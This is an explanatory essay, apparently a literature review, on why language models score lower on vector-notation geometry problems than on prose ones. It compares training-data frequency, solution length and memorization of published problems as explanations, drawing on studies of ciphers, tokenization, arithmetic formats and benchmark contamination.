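In the triangle problem, the final answer is 30 in every encoding, so its probability can't cause a gap. The prompts probably differ in probability, but prompt probability had the weakest of the three effects. The argument applies most naturally to the text a model writes while working out the answer, such as the cross product in a vector solution. If such calculations are rare in the training data, the model has had less practice with them, and each correct line is less probable as text. McCoy and colleagues did not test this, and they left out post-training, which may add such practice.

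### Common and rare versions of a task

McCoy and colleagues tested the prediction about tasks by comparing common ones with rare ones of similar difficulty. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, for five pairs:

| Common version | Rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | Decode one with a shift of 2 | 51 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76 | 3 |
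| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse order | 80 | 32 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Translate into an invented variant | 39 | 13 |

The multiplication in the third row is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. In the acronym pair, both versions had the same correct answers and drew their words from the same vocabulary. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 words in a separate test, so an inability to identify the letters inside tokens doesn't explain the failures. Finding the second letter of a word may be slightly harder than finding the first, but that alone seems unlikely to lower accuracy from 76 to 3 percent.

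The ciphers separate frequency from difficulty most clearly. McCoy and colleagues tested all 25 possible shifts and estimated how often each occurs in C4, a public corpus of web text. GPT-4 scored at least 50 percent on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3 percent on every other shift. A shift of 2 can't be much harder than both 1 and 3. With a shift of 13, moving letters forward or backward gives the same result, but GPT-4 did even better on shifts of 1 and 3, which don't have this advantage.

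GPT-4's scores on shift ciphers also complicate the frequency explanation. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 scored 82 percent with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents from C4. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers on online forums, while shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers. A model might also learn more from an explanation than from an enciphered message. The same could be true of vectors, where a few good textbooks might help more than many passing uses of the notation.

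In the sorting tests, GPT-4 was 48 points more accurate at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. The phrase "in alphabetical order" appears about 150 times as often in C4 as "in reverse alphabetical order". Sorting numbers serves as a control, because "in descending order" appears only about 1.5 times as often as "in ascending order". GPT-4 scored 80 percent on descending order and 82 percent on ascending order. Reversing the order therefore doesn't always make the task much harder for the model, and the large gap appeared only where the phrases differed greatly in frequency.

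McCoy and colleagues estimated how often a task is carried out by counting how often people mention it, which gives only a rough measure of task frequency.

McCoy and colleagues also discuss a study by Wu and colleagues from the same year, which compared standard tasks with counterfactual versions, where the prompt changes a usual assumption. For example, a prompt might say that Python numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, so that item 1 of the list a, b, c is a rather than b. Models reliably did worse under the changed rules. Wu and colleagues did not count how often each version appears in a corpus, but the usual rule is surely far more common. The result is again evidence about the frequency of tasks rather than encodings.

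### What happened with a reasoning model

GPT-4 answered these questions without a long reasoning stage. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* repeats some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. On the five original pairs of tasks, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions. This could mean that task frequency no longer affected it, or that the tests were too easy for o1 to show a difference.

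Some of the difference returned on harder tests. When all the words in a list began with the letter *i*, so that o1 had to compare at least the second letters, it was substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse order. On ciphers, it did better with the common shift only when the hidden sentence was less probable. Output probability still had a large effect, and accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable.

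The o1 model used far more reasoning tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common versions, even though its accuracy was almost the same on both. It used almost the same number on both versions of the other three tasks. The extra reasoning seems to have let o1 handle some unfamiliar tasks. A model could likewise score equally on prose and vectors but need more reasoning for one of them.

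The tests on o1 measure the frequency of tasks and the probability of answers, as the earlier tests on GPT-4 did. They weaken the case for a large frequency effect in current models. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the original tests would probably be too easy for them. Any remaining effect would be more likely to show up in harder problems or in token counts, but GeoRepEval reports only whether answers were correct and consistent, not token counts.

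### Names, expressions and answers

In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) also counted how often people and places appear in a public corpus. They used Dolma, an 11-terabyte corpus used to train the OLMo models, searching for every known name of each person or place and adding up the results. They then tested whether models recognize a fact equally well in both directions. For example, if Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, then Raul has a sibling named Diego, but Diego appears far more often in text than Raul.

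The experiment used four relations that work in both directions: siblings, marriages, shared borders and twin towns. Each model answered a question or judged a statement with one word, such as "yes" or "true". OLMo 2 recognized more facts when the common name came before the rare one than when the order was reversed. Order made no significant difference when both names were very common, with more than 100,000 appearances each.

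This is close to an encoding gap because the two sentences have the same content and the same correct answer. But they also contain the same two names, so the total frequency of the names is the same for both. He and colleagues counted names, not how often sentences about siblings begin with the less famous one. The score also covers only true facts, so a model that tended to agree with any sentence beginning with a famous name would seem to recognize more facts in that order.

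Whole expressions can be common or rare too. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tests whether models can restore scrambled expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean to their original order. Models exactly restored 30.2 percent of the most frequent group, 19.5 percent of the middle group and 9.9 percent of the least frequent. The pattern held in each language setting. Other features, such as how far the characters had moved, also helped predict success, so frequency was only part of the explanation. Because a model can restore a familiar expression from memory, the result is closer to an effect of how often it saw a particular problem than of how often it saw a notation.

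*What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the weakest correlation with frequency. The study sampled 25.7 billion tokens from the training mixture of a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo and counted short phrases ending in the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. It then tested whether these counts predicted how much the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternatives, rather than its accuracy, changed between 83 billion and about 2.5 trillion tokens of training.

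Answer frequency was the strongest predictor in that analysis, but lower frequencies were associated with larger gains. Its partial R² was about 0.021, so it explained about 2 percent of the variation left over by the other predictors. One plausible reason is that the model had already learned many common answers by 83 billion tokens and had less left to gain on them. This would be compatible with common answers being easier throughout.

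We therefore can't conclude from the figure of 2 percent that frequency has little effect on accuracy. Counts from a sample are also noisy, and searches for exact phrases miss the same knowledge when it is worded differently. However, answer frequency left most of the variation unexplained, which is a reason not to use it alone to predict what a model will learn late in training.

Another result from Su and colleagues looks much stronger. They grouped questions by the probability that a separate set of models assigned to the question and its correct answer. On average, accuracy at the end of training was 31 points lower for the least probable fifth of questions than for the most probable fifth, after adjusting for chance. This fits the argument about probable outputs, but the test counted the model's most probable answer as its choice. Under that rule, models are almost bound to do badly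 on questions with improbable correct answers, whatever made those answers improbable. The groups are also based on models' estimates of the text's probability, which depend on difficulty as well as frequency.

### Counts that come close to an encoding

McCoy and colleagues' cipher test may be the closest this research comes to testing encodings whose frequency has been counted. They enciphered the same 100 English sentences with every alphabet shift, so the correct answers stayed the same and only the written form and the rule for reading it changed. Accuracy was high only for the three most common shifts. But the model had to apply a different rule for each shift, so the task changed along with the encoding.

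Their Pig Latin tests have the same structure, but the results were less favourable to this view. Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay", but its variants differ in what they add to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, McCoy and colleagues found 68 cases of the variant that adds "way" to these words, 46 of the one that adds "ay", 26 of "yay" and 8 of "hay". They also tested a variant that adds "say", of which they found no cases.

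When models translated English into these variants, accuracy generally rose with the variant's frequency. When they translated back into English, the variant made no significant difference. Translating back is more like reading a problem in an unfamiliar encoding, because the input varies and the answer doesn't. McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending may be easier than producing one. If something similar happens in geometry, a model could read vector notation easily but still make mistakes when calculating in it. However, the variants differ by only a letter in some words, which is a much smaller change than going from prose to vectors.

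The clearest attempt to separate the frequency of a form from that of its content is a study of factual recall. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* uses partial correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together after accounting for a third, to test whether models do better with a common written form of a name when the person or thing it refers to is equally common.

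The frequency of the person or thing and the frequency of the written form each often correlated positively with accuracy after accounting for the other, both across all the questions and among those that used alternative names. When the questions used only standard names, the frequency of the person or thing still predicted accuracy, but the frequency of the written form usually had a correlation near or below zero. The frequency of a form may therefore matter mainly when the form is unusual. This supports the basic idea behind the frequency hypothesis, though recalling a fact under another name is very different from calculating an area with vectors.

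None of these studies compares accuracy on geometry problems in prose, coordinates and vectors with counts of how often such problems appear in each encoding. Reddy and colleagues counted how often encodings appear, but only for different ways of punctuating numbers. The correlations make it plausible that rarity contributes to the vector gap, especially through unfamiliar calculations, but they don't show how many of the 7 points it explains.

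## The view that some encodings take more work to solve

A model trained on equal amounts of prose and vector geometry could still do worse on vectors, because a problem can take more calculation in one encoding than another. Each extra calculation is another chance to make a mistake. If this is the main cause of the 7-point gap on the geometry benchmark, balancing the training data would not remove it.

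Jawandhia and colleagues offer three conjectures of this kind alongside the frequency hypothesis. The first is that the surface complexity of vector problems, which tend to be longer and contain more symbols, may make them harder to process. The second is that vector solutions are longer. The third is that vector algebra has strict rules about signs and components, so errors build up. The researchers found that models frequently stated the right vector formula and then made a sign error when expanding it.

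### Counting the steps in the triangle problem

The prose version of the triangle problem takes two multiplications, ½ × 5 × 12. The general vector method starts from the positions of the three corners in three-dimensional space and takes about 22 operations:

- 6 subtractions, to find the vectors AB and AC
- 6 multiplications and 3 subtractions, for their cross product
- 3 squares, 2 additions and a square root, for the length of the cross product
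- 1 halving

Jawandhia and colleagues count 19 operations versus 1 because they leave out the two additions and the halving and treat the prose formula as a single operation.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error spoils the answer, its chance of solving a problem with *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, this gives:

0.99² ≈ 0.98 for prose

0.99²² ≈ 0.80 for vectors

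The model is equally good at every step in both encodings, but its overall accuracy differs by 18 points. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes the same relationship for an ideal reasoning model, with the logarithm of accuracy falling in proportion to the number of steps.

However, few vector problems need all 22 operations. The table shows how the count changes with the way the problem gives its vectors:

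| Version of the problem | Operations | Success at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with legs of 5 and 12 | 2 | 98% |
| Vectors, from three points in space | 22 | 80% |
| Vectors, from three points in a plane | 8 | 92% |
| Vectors, with AB = 5*i* and AC = 12*j* | 2 | 98% |

In the last version, the problem gives both vectors, and most of their components are zero. The solver only has to multiply 5 by 12 and halve the result, which is the same work as in the prose version. A model might still write out the general formula, zeros included, and make a mistake, but that extra work would come from the method and not from the problem.

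The number of operations also doesn't seem to explain why models do worse with vectors than with coordinates on area and distance problems. Finding a distance, or an area from three points in a plane, takes about the same arithmetic with vectors as with the coordinate formula. Yet Jawandhia and colleagues describe distance problems that models solved with the coordinate formula but failed when the problem asked for the length of a vector. Across all problems, the eleven models scored on average about 4 points lower with coordinates than with prose, and about 7 points lower with vectors, though some problems that don't involve areas or distances may need much longer solutions in vectors than in coordinates.

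### Whether errors add up this way

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states that the formula assumes the model is equally accurate at every step, makes independent errors, and never corrects itself. The calculation for the triangle also treats a square root as no harder than a subtraction.

They then tested models on a long but easy task. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total with no written reasoning. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of the totals right. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per step, it would still have been getting 86 percent of the totals right at turn 15.

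This was partly because errors led to more errors. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, the models became less accurate on later turns. For models that behave like this, a longer vector solution could reduce accuracy more than the formula predicts.

Models that reason before answering did much better. Earlier mistakes did not affect the reasoning versions of Qwen3, and GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Under the formula, that implies about 99.99 percent accuracy per step, so 22 steps would lower accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. This estimate of the loss is probably too low, because vector algebra is harder than looking up and adding numbers. Still, the number of steps looks like a weak explanation for any large gap in a strong reasoning model.

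Models can also get longer problems wrong without making an arithmetic mistake. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) took 50 school word problems that involve adding several numbers and attached up to six extra clauses, each with something more to add. All ten models they tested became less accurate as the number of clauses grew. A common error was to leave a number out of the final sum or include it twice.

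*OMEGA* (2025) describes a similar pattern in problems about the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent rows in a grid of numbers. Final accuracy fell as the problems became more complex, but the calculations the models carried out became more reliable. The models seemed to rely on heuristics rather than work through the full procedure. Extra work may therefore lower accuracy partly because models skip it. If so, counting the operations and multiplying their probabilities of success gives the wrong explanation for the drop in accuracy, even when it predicts about the right size.

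### Equal training data and unequal accuracy

The best evidence that encodings can differ in difficulty comes from small models trained from scratch on the same number of examples in each format. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained models with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. Some models learned to write the answer normally (128 + 367 = 495) and others backwards (128 + 367 = 594).

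A model that produces one digit at a time can add more easily if it writes the answer backwards. The first digit of a sum can depend on every digit in the problem. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1000. A model that writes the answer in the usual order has to settle that first digit before writing any of the others. If it starts with the last digit, it needs only two digits and a possible carry at each step, as in the method children learn at school.

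The models scored 87.2 percent with normal answers and 99.97 percent with reversed ones. Accuracy on reversed answers rose sharply at around 2,500 training examples, whereas accuracy on normal answers levelled off even with 10,000. Digit order may not explain all of the difference, because Lee and colleagues put a marker at each end of the reversed examples but not the normal ones. They had found earlier that padding numbers to a fixed length helped in both formats, and that a single marker could have the same effect.

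A long solution made of very simple steps can be easier to learn than a short one that makes the model do everything at once. When each example included a detailed written calculation, the models learned to add perfectly from about 1,000 examples, although the examples averaged 281 tokens instead of 13. The length of a vector solution is therefore only a rough guide to its difficulty.

Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, found far larger differences. They used six tasks in which each number in the answer depends on the one before it. In one, the model adds the next input to the previous result and replaces any negative total with zero, so the inputs 3, −5 and 4 give 3, 0 and 4. With 100,000 training examples and answers 20 numbers long, models that wrote the results in this order got 99.6 to 100 percent of the answers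 entirely right, compared with 0.1 to 9.4 percent for models that had to write them in reverse. In reverse, the model has to work out every result before it can write its first number.

But it isn't always possible to tell in advance which format will be easier. Zhao and colleagues trained models of almost the same size as Lee's on a million sums of four numbers. With equal data, the models learned faster with normal answers than with reversed ones, even though the reversed format is closer to the method taught in school. In both formats, they learned the leading digits first, the opposite of the school method. Zhao and colleagues argue that models start with whatever pattern is easiest to pick up from the data, and the leading digit of a sum is partly predictable from the leading digits of the inputs.

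These experiments change only how a model writes its answer. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) changed the notation of both the problem and the answer, which is closer to a change of encoding. They trained 56 models on the same task, each with numbers written in a different base from 2 to 57, using about 300 million examples per model.

The task comes from the Collatz sequence. The model has to triple an odd number, add 1 and halve the result, repeating these steps until it reaches an even number, and then halve that number until it is odd again. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and then 13, which is the answer. The model has to write the answer without writing the numbers in between.

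Accuracy was 99.7 percent in the best bases (24, 16 and 32), 37 percent in base 11 and 25 percent in base 3. Nearly all the even bases reached at least 88 percent, while most odd bases stayed below 80. The number of repetitions depends on how the starting number ends in binary. In an even base, the last digit shows whether a number is odd or even, and in base 16 or 32 it shows several binary digits. In an odd base, a model has to combine all the digits to find out whether the number is even.

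All the models learned the same kinds of input in the same order, but those with odd bases learned more slowly and might have caught up with more examples. The harder notation seems to make a model need more data. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) reports that, in ordinary arithmetic, models trained from scratch also needed less data to reach a given performance in base 10 than in base 100 or 1,000. In multiplication, the advantage of base 10 grew with more data.

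The experiments used small models trained for narrow tasks, none of which involved solving geometry problems. The results show that equal amounts of data don't guarantee equal accuracy, but they don't show that extra difficulty causes the vector gap.

### How numbers split into tokens

The way text splits into tokens can also make one notation harder than another. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read long numbers in groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Written with commas, 8,302,080 splits into 8, 302 and 080, and the commas are separate tokens. The groups then line up by place value even when the model adds numbers of different lengths or the sum has more digits than either number.

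In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add numbers with seven to nine digits. Writing the numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

Singh and Strouse also tried other separators, including # and $, in case commas helped only because numbers with commas are more familiar. GPT-3.5 did about as well with these separators as with commas. Text such as 8#302#080 is surely much rarer than 8302080, but it led to better results. The eight solved examples in each prompt may have helped the model get used to the odd notation, but this is still one of the clearest cases of a rare encoding working better than a common one.

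The errors also suggest that alignment matters. Without separators, GPT-3.5 did almost as well as with commas when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer than both, its accuracy fell to 8.25 percent. Both kinds of problem use the same notation, so unfamiliarity with long numbers can't explain the difference. Adding separators in the wrong places did not help, so the benefit of commas did not come just from having more tokens in which to compute.

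Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested the effect of tokens in models trained from scratch on three-digit addition. The models had the same design and training data, but some handled each digit as a token and others handled each whole number as one. The digits were in reverse order throughout. The table gives the accuracy of the five best saved copies of each type of model, in percent:

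| Numbers in the problem | Numbers in the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | Separate digits | 100.0 |
| Separate digits | Whole | 98.9 |
| Whole | Separate digits | 98.6 |
| Whole | Whole | 85.3 |

Baeumel and colleagues argue that the form of the answer causes the difference, because a model that writes a whole number has to work out every digit at once. Their training curves support this, but the accuracies in the table support it less clearly. Accuracy fell by little more than 1 point when only the problem or only the answer used whole numbers, and by about 15 points when both did, so the combination seems to matter more than either change alone.

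Tokens probably don't explain much of the triangle example, because 5 and 12 are short numbers in every version. They could matter more for symbols such as *i* and *j*, or for long lists of components, but GeoRepEval did not test this.

### What the surface controls in GeoRepEval remove

The GeoRepEval regression, in which the encoding still mattered for eight of the eleven models, adjusts only for prompt length and symbol density, not for the length of the solution. The short prompt "Find the area of the triangle with vertices (1, 2, 3), (4, 0, 5) and (2, 2, 7)" takes 22 operations by the general vector method, while a long story about a farmer's rectangular field might need a single multiplication. Two prompts can therefore match in length and symbol density while one takes ten times as much work.

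The part of the gap that the regression attributes to the encoding includes any effect of longer solutions as well as any effect of unfamiliar notation. The result therefore can't support the frequency hypothesis over the view that vectors take more work. Jawandhia and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments isolates the length of the procedure.

The models wrote out their reasoning, so researchers could count the operations or tokens in each response. Adjusting for these counts would help, but it could also mislead. A model that has difficulty with unfamiliar notation may write more, in which case the length of its response is partly a result of the difficulty rather than its cause.

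### Accuracy per step can depend on practice

A supporter of the frequency hypothesis can accept that vector problems take more steps but question the assumption that accuracy per step is the same in both encodings. A model that has seen few cross products may make more errors per step when computing them. If its accuracy per step were 98 percent in vectors and 99 percent in prose, it would solve 64 percent of the 22-step vector problems, and the gap would grow from 18 to 34 points. If more practice raised its accuracy in vectors to 99.9 percent per step, it would solve 98 percent of them, and the gap would vanish even though the problems still took 22 steps.

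Lee and colleagues found some evidence that familiarity matters in this way. They took small models that could already add three-digit numbers in one format and trained them on four-digit sums. The models learned fastest when the format stayed the same.

They also gave GPT-3, which had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text, 1,000 examples of arithmetic with answers in either normal or reversed order. On addition problems, the largest version scored 34 percent with normal answers and 80.9 percent with reversed ones. On subtraction problems, it scored 84.8 percent with normal answers and 66.0 percent with reversed ones. Small models with no earlier training had done better with reversed answers in subtraction too, so the format was not the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to unlearn the normal order. The effect of its earlier training seems to have outweighed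 the benefit of the easier procedure in subtraction but not in addition, and it isn't clear why.

If the two explanations combine like this, adding vector text to the training data could shrink the gap even if vectors are harder than prose. Comparing problems that take the same number of steps, such as the prose triangle and the version with AB = 5*i* and AC = 12*j*, would be more informative. Any remaining gap would be hard to explain by solution length. Researchers could also compare short and long solutions in vector notation, which would be equally familiar in both cases. Jawandhia and colleagues have released their problems, so researchers should be able to sort them by number of steps and make a first attempt at both comparisons.

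## The view that models remember problems, not formats

A model may do better on one version of a problem because it has seen that version before, even if the two encodings are equally common in the training data and take the same amount of work. Textbook exercises often appear online with their solutions, while a version that researchers wrote for a new test probably doesn't appear anywhere. If a model remembers the published version, its higher score on that version can look like an effect of the encoding.

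In both this explanation and the frequency hypothesis, the gap comes from the training data. If the frequency hypothesis is right, training on more vector geometry should also help with vector problems the model has never seen, but if models only remember particular problems, it would help only with the problems in the extra training data.

### How memory could imitate an encoding gap

Suppose a model can work out a share *a* of the problems in any encoding. It also remembers the answers to a share *m* of them, but only in their published wording, and these are no easier or harder than the rest. Then:

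accuracy on published versions = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

accuracy on rewritten versions = *a*

gap = *m* × (1 − *a*)

The models in GeoRepEval solved about 38 percent of the vector problems on average. If every published version was in prose, a 7-point gap would mean the models remembered about 11 percent of the problems (0.07 ÷ 0.62), or 18 of the 158. Claude Haiku's 13-point gap would mean it remembered about 25 percent. Both figures seem possible for problems from popular school textbooks.

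GeoRepEval is open to this worry because its problems come from textbooks and Gemini Pro wrote the variants. Jawandhia and colleagues don't report which encoding each problem had in its book. Most were probably written in prose, but the books go up to the final year of school, so some may have used coordinates or vectors. Gemini Pro generated some additional problems, which no model could have remembered from a book.

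The paper raises a different contamination risk. One of the tested models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the variants. If this helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, it didn't help much with vectors, where the model still lost 13 points.

### Problems first published in vectors

One way to separate memory from encoding is to include problems that first appeared in vector form and convert them to prose. Let *e* be the true advantage of prose over vectors, and *c* the advantage of whichever version came first, both in percentage points. The gap between prose and vectors is then:

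*e* + *c* for problems first published in prose

*e* − *c* for problems first published in vectors

Half the sum of the two gaps gives *e*, and half their difference gives *c*. The table shows three possible outcomes, all of which start from a 7-point gap on prose originals:

| Gap on prose originals | Gap on vector originals | Effect of encoding (*e*) | Advantage of the original (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
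| 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | −7 | 0 | 7 |

The calculation assumes that models remember both sets of originals equally well, which might be false if websites copy prose exercises more often. The value of *c* also includes any other advantage of the original. For example, a textbook author may write more clearly than Gemini Pro, and an exercise designed for cross products may be awkward in prose.

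Rewording each problem within its own encoding would help with the first of these difficulties. "What area does a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 enclose?" is still prose, but it no longer matches the remembered wording. If accuracy falls as much after this change as it does when the problem is rewritten in vectors, the encoding probably isn't the cause. No published study appears to have run the full test on geometry.

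### Searching for copies

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) that a test problem shares with a training document. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models released in November, describes a search for shared runs of 8 tokens. The matches are then scored, giving more weight to rare runs and requiring closer matches for short questions. According to the report, this search will miss paraphrased or translated problems. It would probably also miss a vector version of a prose problem.

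Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025, *INFINI-GRAM MINI*) built an index that can search 46 terabytes of text for exact matches. They cut each test question into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and called the question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of its pieces appeared in a corpus.

The prose version of the triangle problem is 60 characters long, so it yields only three pieces. All three contain "5 and 12", so if a web page had the same problem with "5 cm and 12 cm", none would match and the problem would count as clean.

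The table gives the percentage of dirty questions in two training corpora and two crawls of the web from early 2025:

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | Next crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |

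The rates for mathematics are mostly low, but they vary a lot between crawls. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a rate of 10 percent means three problems. It is also newer than the first two corpora. A match doesn't always include the answer. In the January crawl, 58 percent of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 30 percent appeared without the answer. About 3 percent were false matches, usually because the question was very short.

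Finding few benchmark problems in a public crawl is weak evidence about what a model saw in training if its developers added other data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests for memorization without access to the corpus, by giving a model the first part of a problem and checking whether it can reproduce the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60 percent, and 39.2 percent from their first 40 percent. Some endings are easy to guess, but guessing can hardly explain so many completions. Xu and colleagues never found more than 7.8 percent of the same benchmark in one corpus.

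Researchers could apply this completion test to the textbook problems in GeoRepEval. If memory causes the gap, the gap should be much smaller on the problems that a model can't complete.

### Searching for paraphrases

To find reworded copies, researchers use embeddings, lists of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data. They took the closest matches to each test problem and had a language model judge whether each was a "semantic duplicate", meaning that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem.

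They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming benchmark. Standard filters missed nearly all of these duplicates. On CodeForces, the best single filter removed 6.5 percent of them, and five filters together removed 10.9 percent. On MBPP, seven filters together removed only 0.6 percent.

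Some of these duplicates could have entered the corpus without a leak from MBPP. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without seeing the benchmark. The definition of a duplicate also includes training examples that pose a more general task or supply the key idea. The number of duplicates therefore partly reflects how common the task is.

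The search can also miss matches. Hand labelling identified CodeForces pairs in which the training example covered only part of the test problem, or the reverse, and the judge missed 30 percent of them. The judge was also given only pairs with very similar embeddings, which might exclude a prose problem paired with its vector version.

Some developers now combine the two kinds of search. *IronLLM* (2026) describes an n-gram search of the pretraining corpus and an embedding search of the fine-tuning data. These searches could still miss a paraphrase in the pretraining corpus.

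### Using new problems

A test newer than the model avoids most of these difficulties. *Seirênes* (2026) presents a method for training models to ignore distractions, and its tests include two mathematics contests from February 2026, after the original models were released. On one, AIME 2026, training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 5.3 to 17.8 percent. Memory of the contest problems is very unlikely to explain this gain.

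But a new problem can closely resemble an old one, and a test is new only to models trained before its release. AIME 2025 came out after Qwen2.5 but before the version of Qwen3 in the same study, so it was a check on memory only for Qwen2.5. For encodings, the solution would be to write new problems and release their prose, coordinate and vector versions together. No version would then have been available for training earlier than the others, so any gap in performance would have to come from something else.

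### Whether memory survives a rewrite

Contamination can create an encoding gap only if what the model remembers is tied to the published wording. If a model could use a remembered prose problem to answer the vector version of the same problem, contamination would raise scores on both versions.

In small models, memory of a problem can depend heavily on its exact wording. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added copies of the MATH test problems to the pretraining data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Up to 10 copies barely changed accuracy, but about 100 copies raised it close to its maximum. When they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, even in models trained on hundreds of copies.

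Changing only the wording thus produced a far larger gap than any in GeoRepEval. However, these models could solve almost none of the problems except from memory. A model that can do school geometry would show a much smaller gap.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, which has 7 billion parameters, on duplicates of half the MBPP exercises and then tested it on the original wording of both halves. The table shows its accuracy in percent:

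| Fine-tuning data | Exercises with a duplicate in the data | Other exercises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 (both halves together) | 46.4 (both halves together) |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Rewritten duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 |

With exact duplicates, Olmo 3 scored about 14 points higher on the exercises it had seen than on those it hadn't. With rewritten duplicates, the difference was 1.5 points, well within the margin of error. This also suggests that memory of a particular problem depends heavily on its wording, although the model had seen similar exercises in its original training.

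On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in stories, the same kind of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 66 percent to 86–88 percent. The improvement was about the same for exact and rewritten duplicates, and for problems with and without a duplicate in the data. The model must have learned something about this type of problem, perhaps from the worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 that came with the duplicates. Contamination of this kind would probably also raise the score on some rewritten problems, which would narrow any gap.

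Models may also recall a problem they saw in another language. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a machine-translated corpus, cites earlier evidence that translated test problems in training data can raise scores without being found by a search for overlapping text. Whether models can also recall a problem when it changes from prose to vectors is a separate question, because the solution often changes along with the words.

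*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the effect of planted test questions grew with the number of repetitions and faded with further training. Questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect after the model had trained on five times as much new text as is usually considered optimal for its size. A popular textbook exercise could have that many copies on homework sites, but nobody seems to have counted the copies of the problems in GeoRepEval.

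GeoRepEval also tested models with random sampling turned off, the setting in which memorization helps most. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, adding randomness cut the accuracy of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little contamination.

### Original and rewritten word problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison of published problems with new variants. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times, which produced 50 sets of variants. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, accuracy on the original problems was in the upper part of the range of accuracies on the 50 sets.

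They suggested contamination as one explanation, and argued more broadly that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. The variants have different answers from the originals, so the drop is not an encoding gap. But the comparison has the same weakness as comparing a textbook problem with its vector version, because in both cases only the original was available to learn from.

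Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models. Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of them, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. The drop was statistically significant for only 8 models. After the Holm correction for testing 20 models, it was significant only for Phi-2, whose accuracy fell from 60.0 to 39.7 percent.

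The original study treated the 100 problems as equally hard. The reanalysis let each template have its own difficulty, which leaves more uncertainty about the effect of changing the names and numbers. A drop in 19 of 20 models still looks like more than noise, even though the models all answered the same problems.

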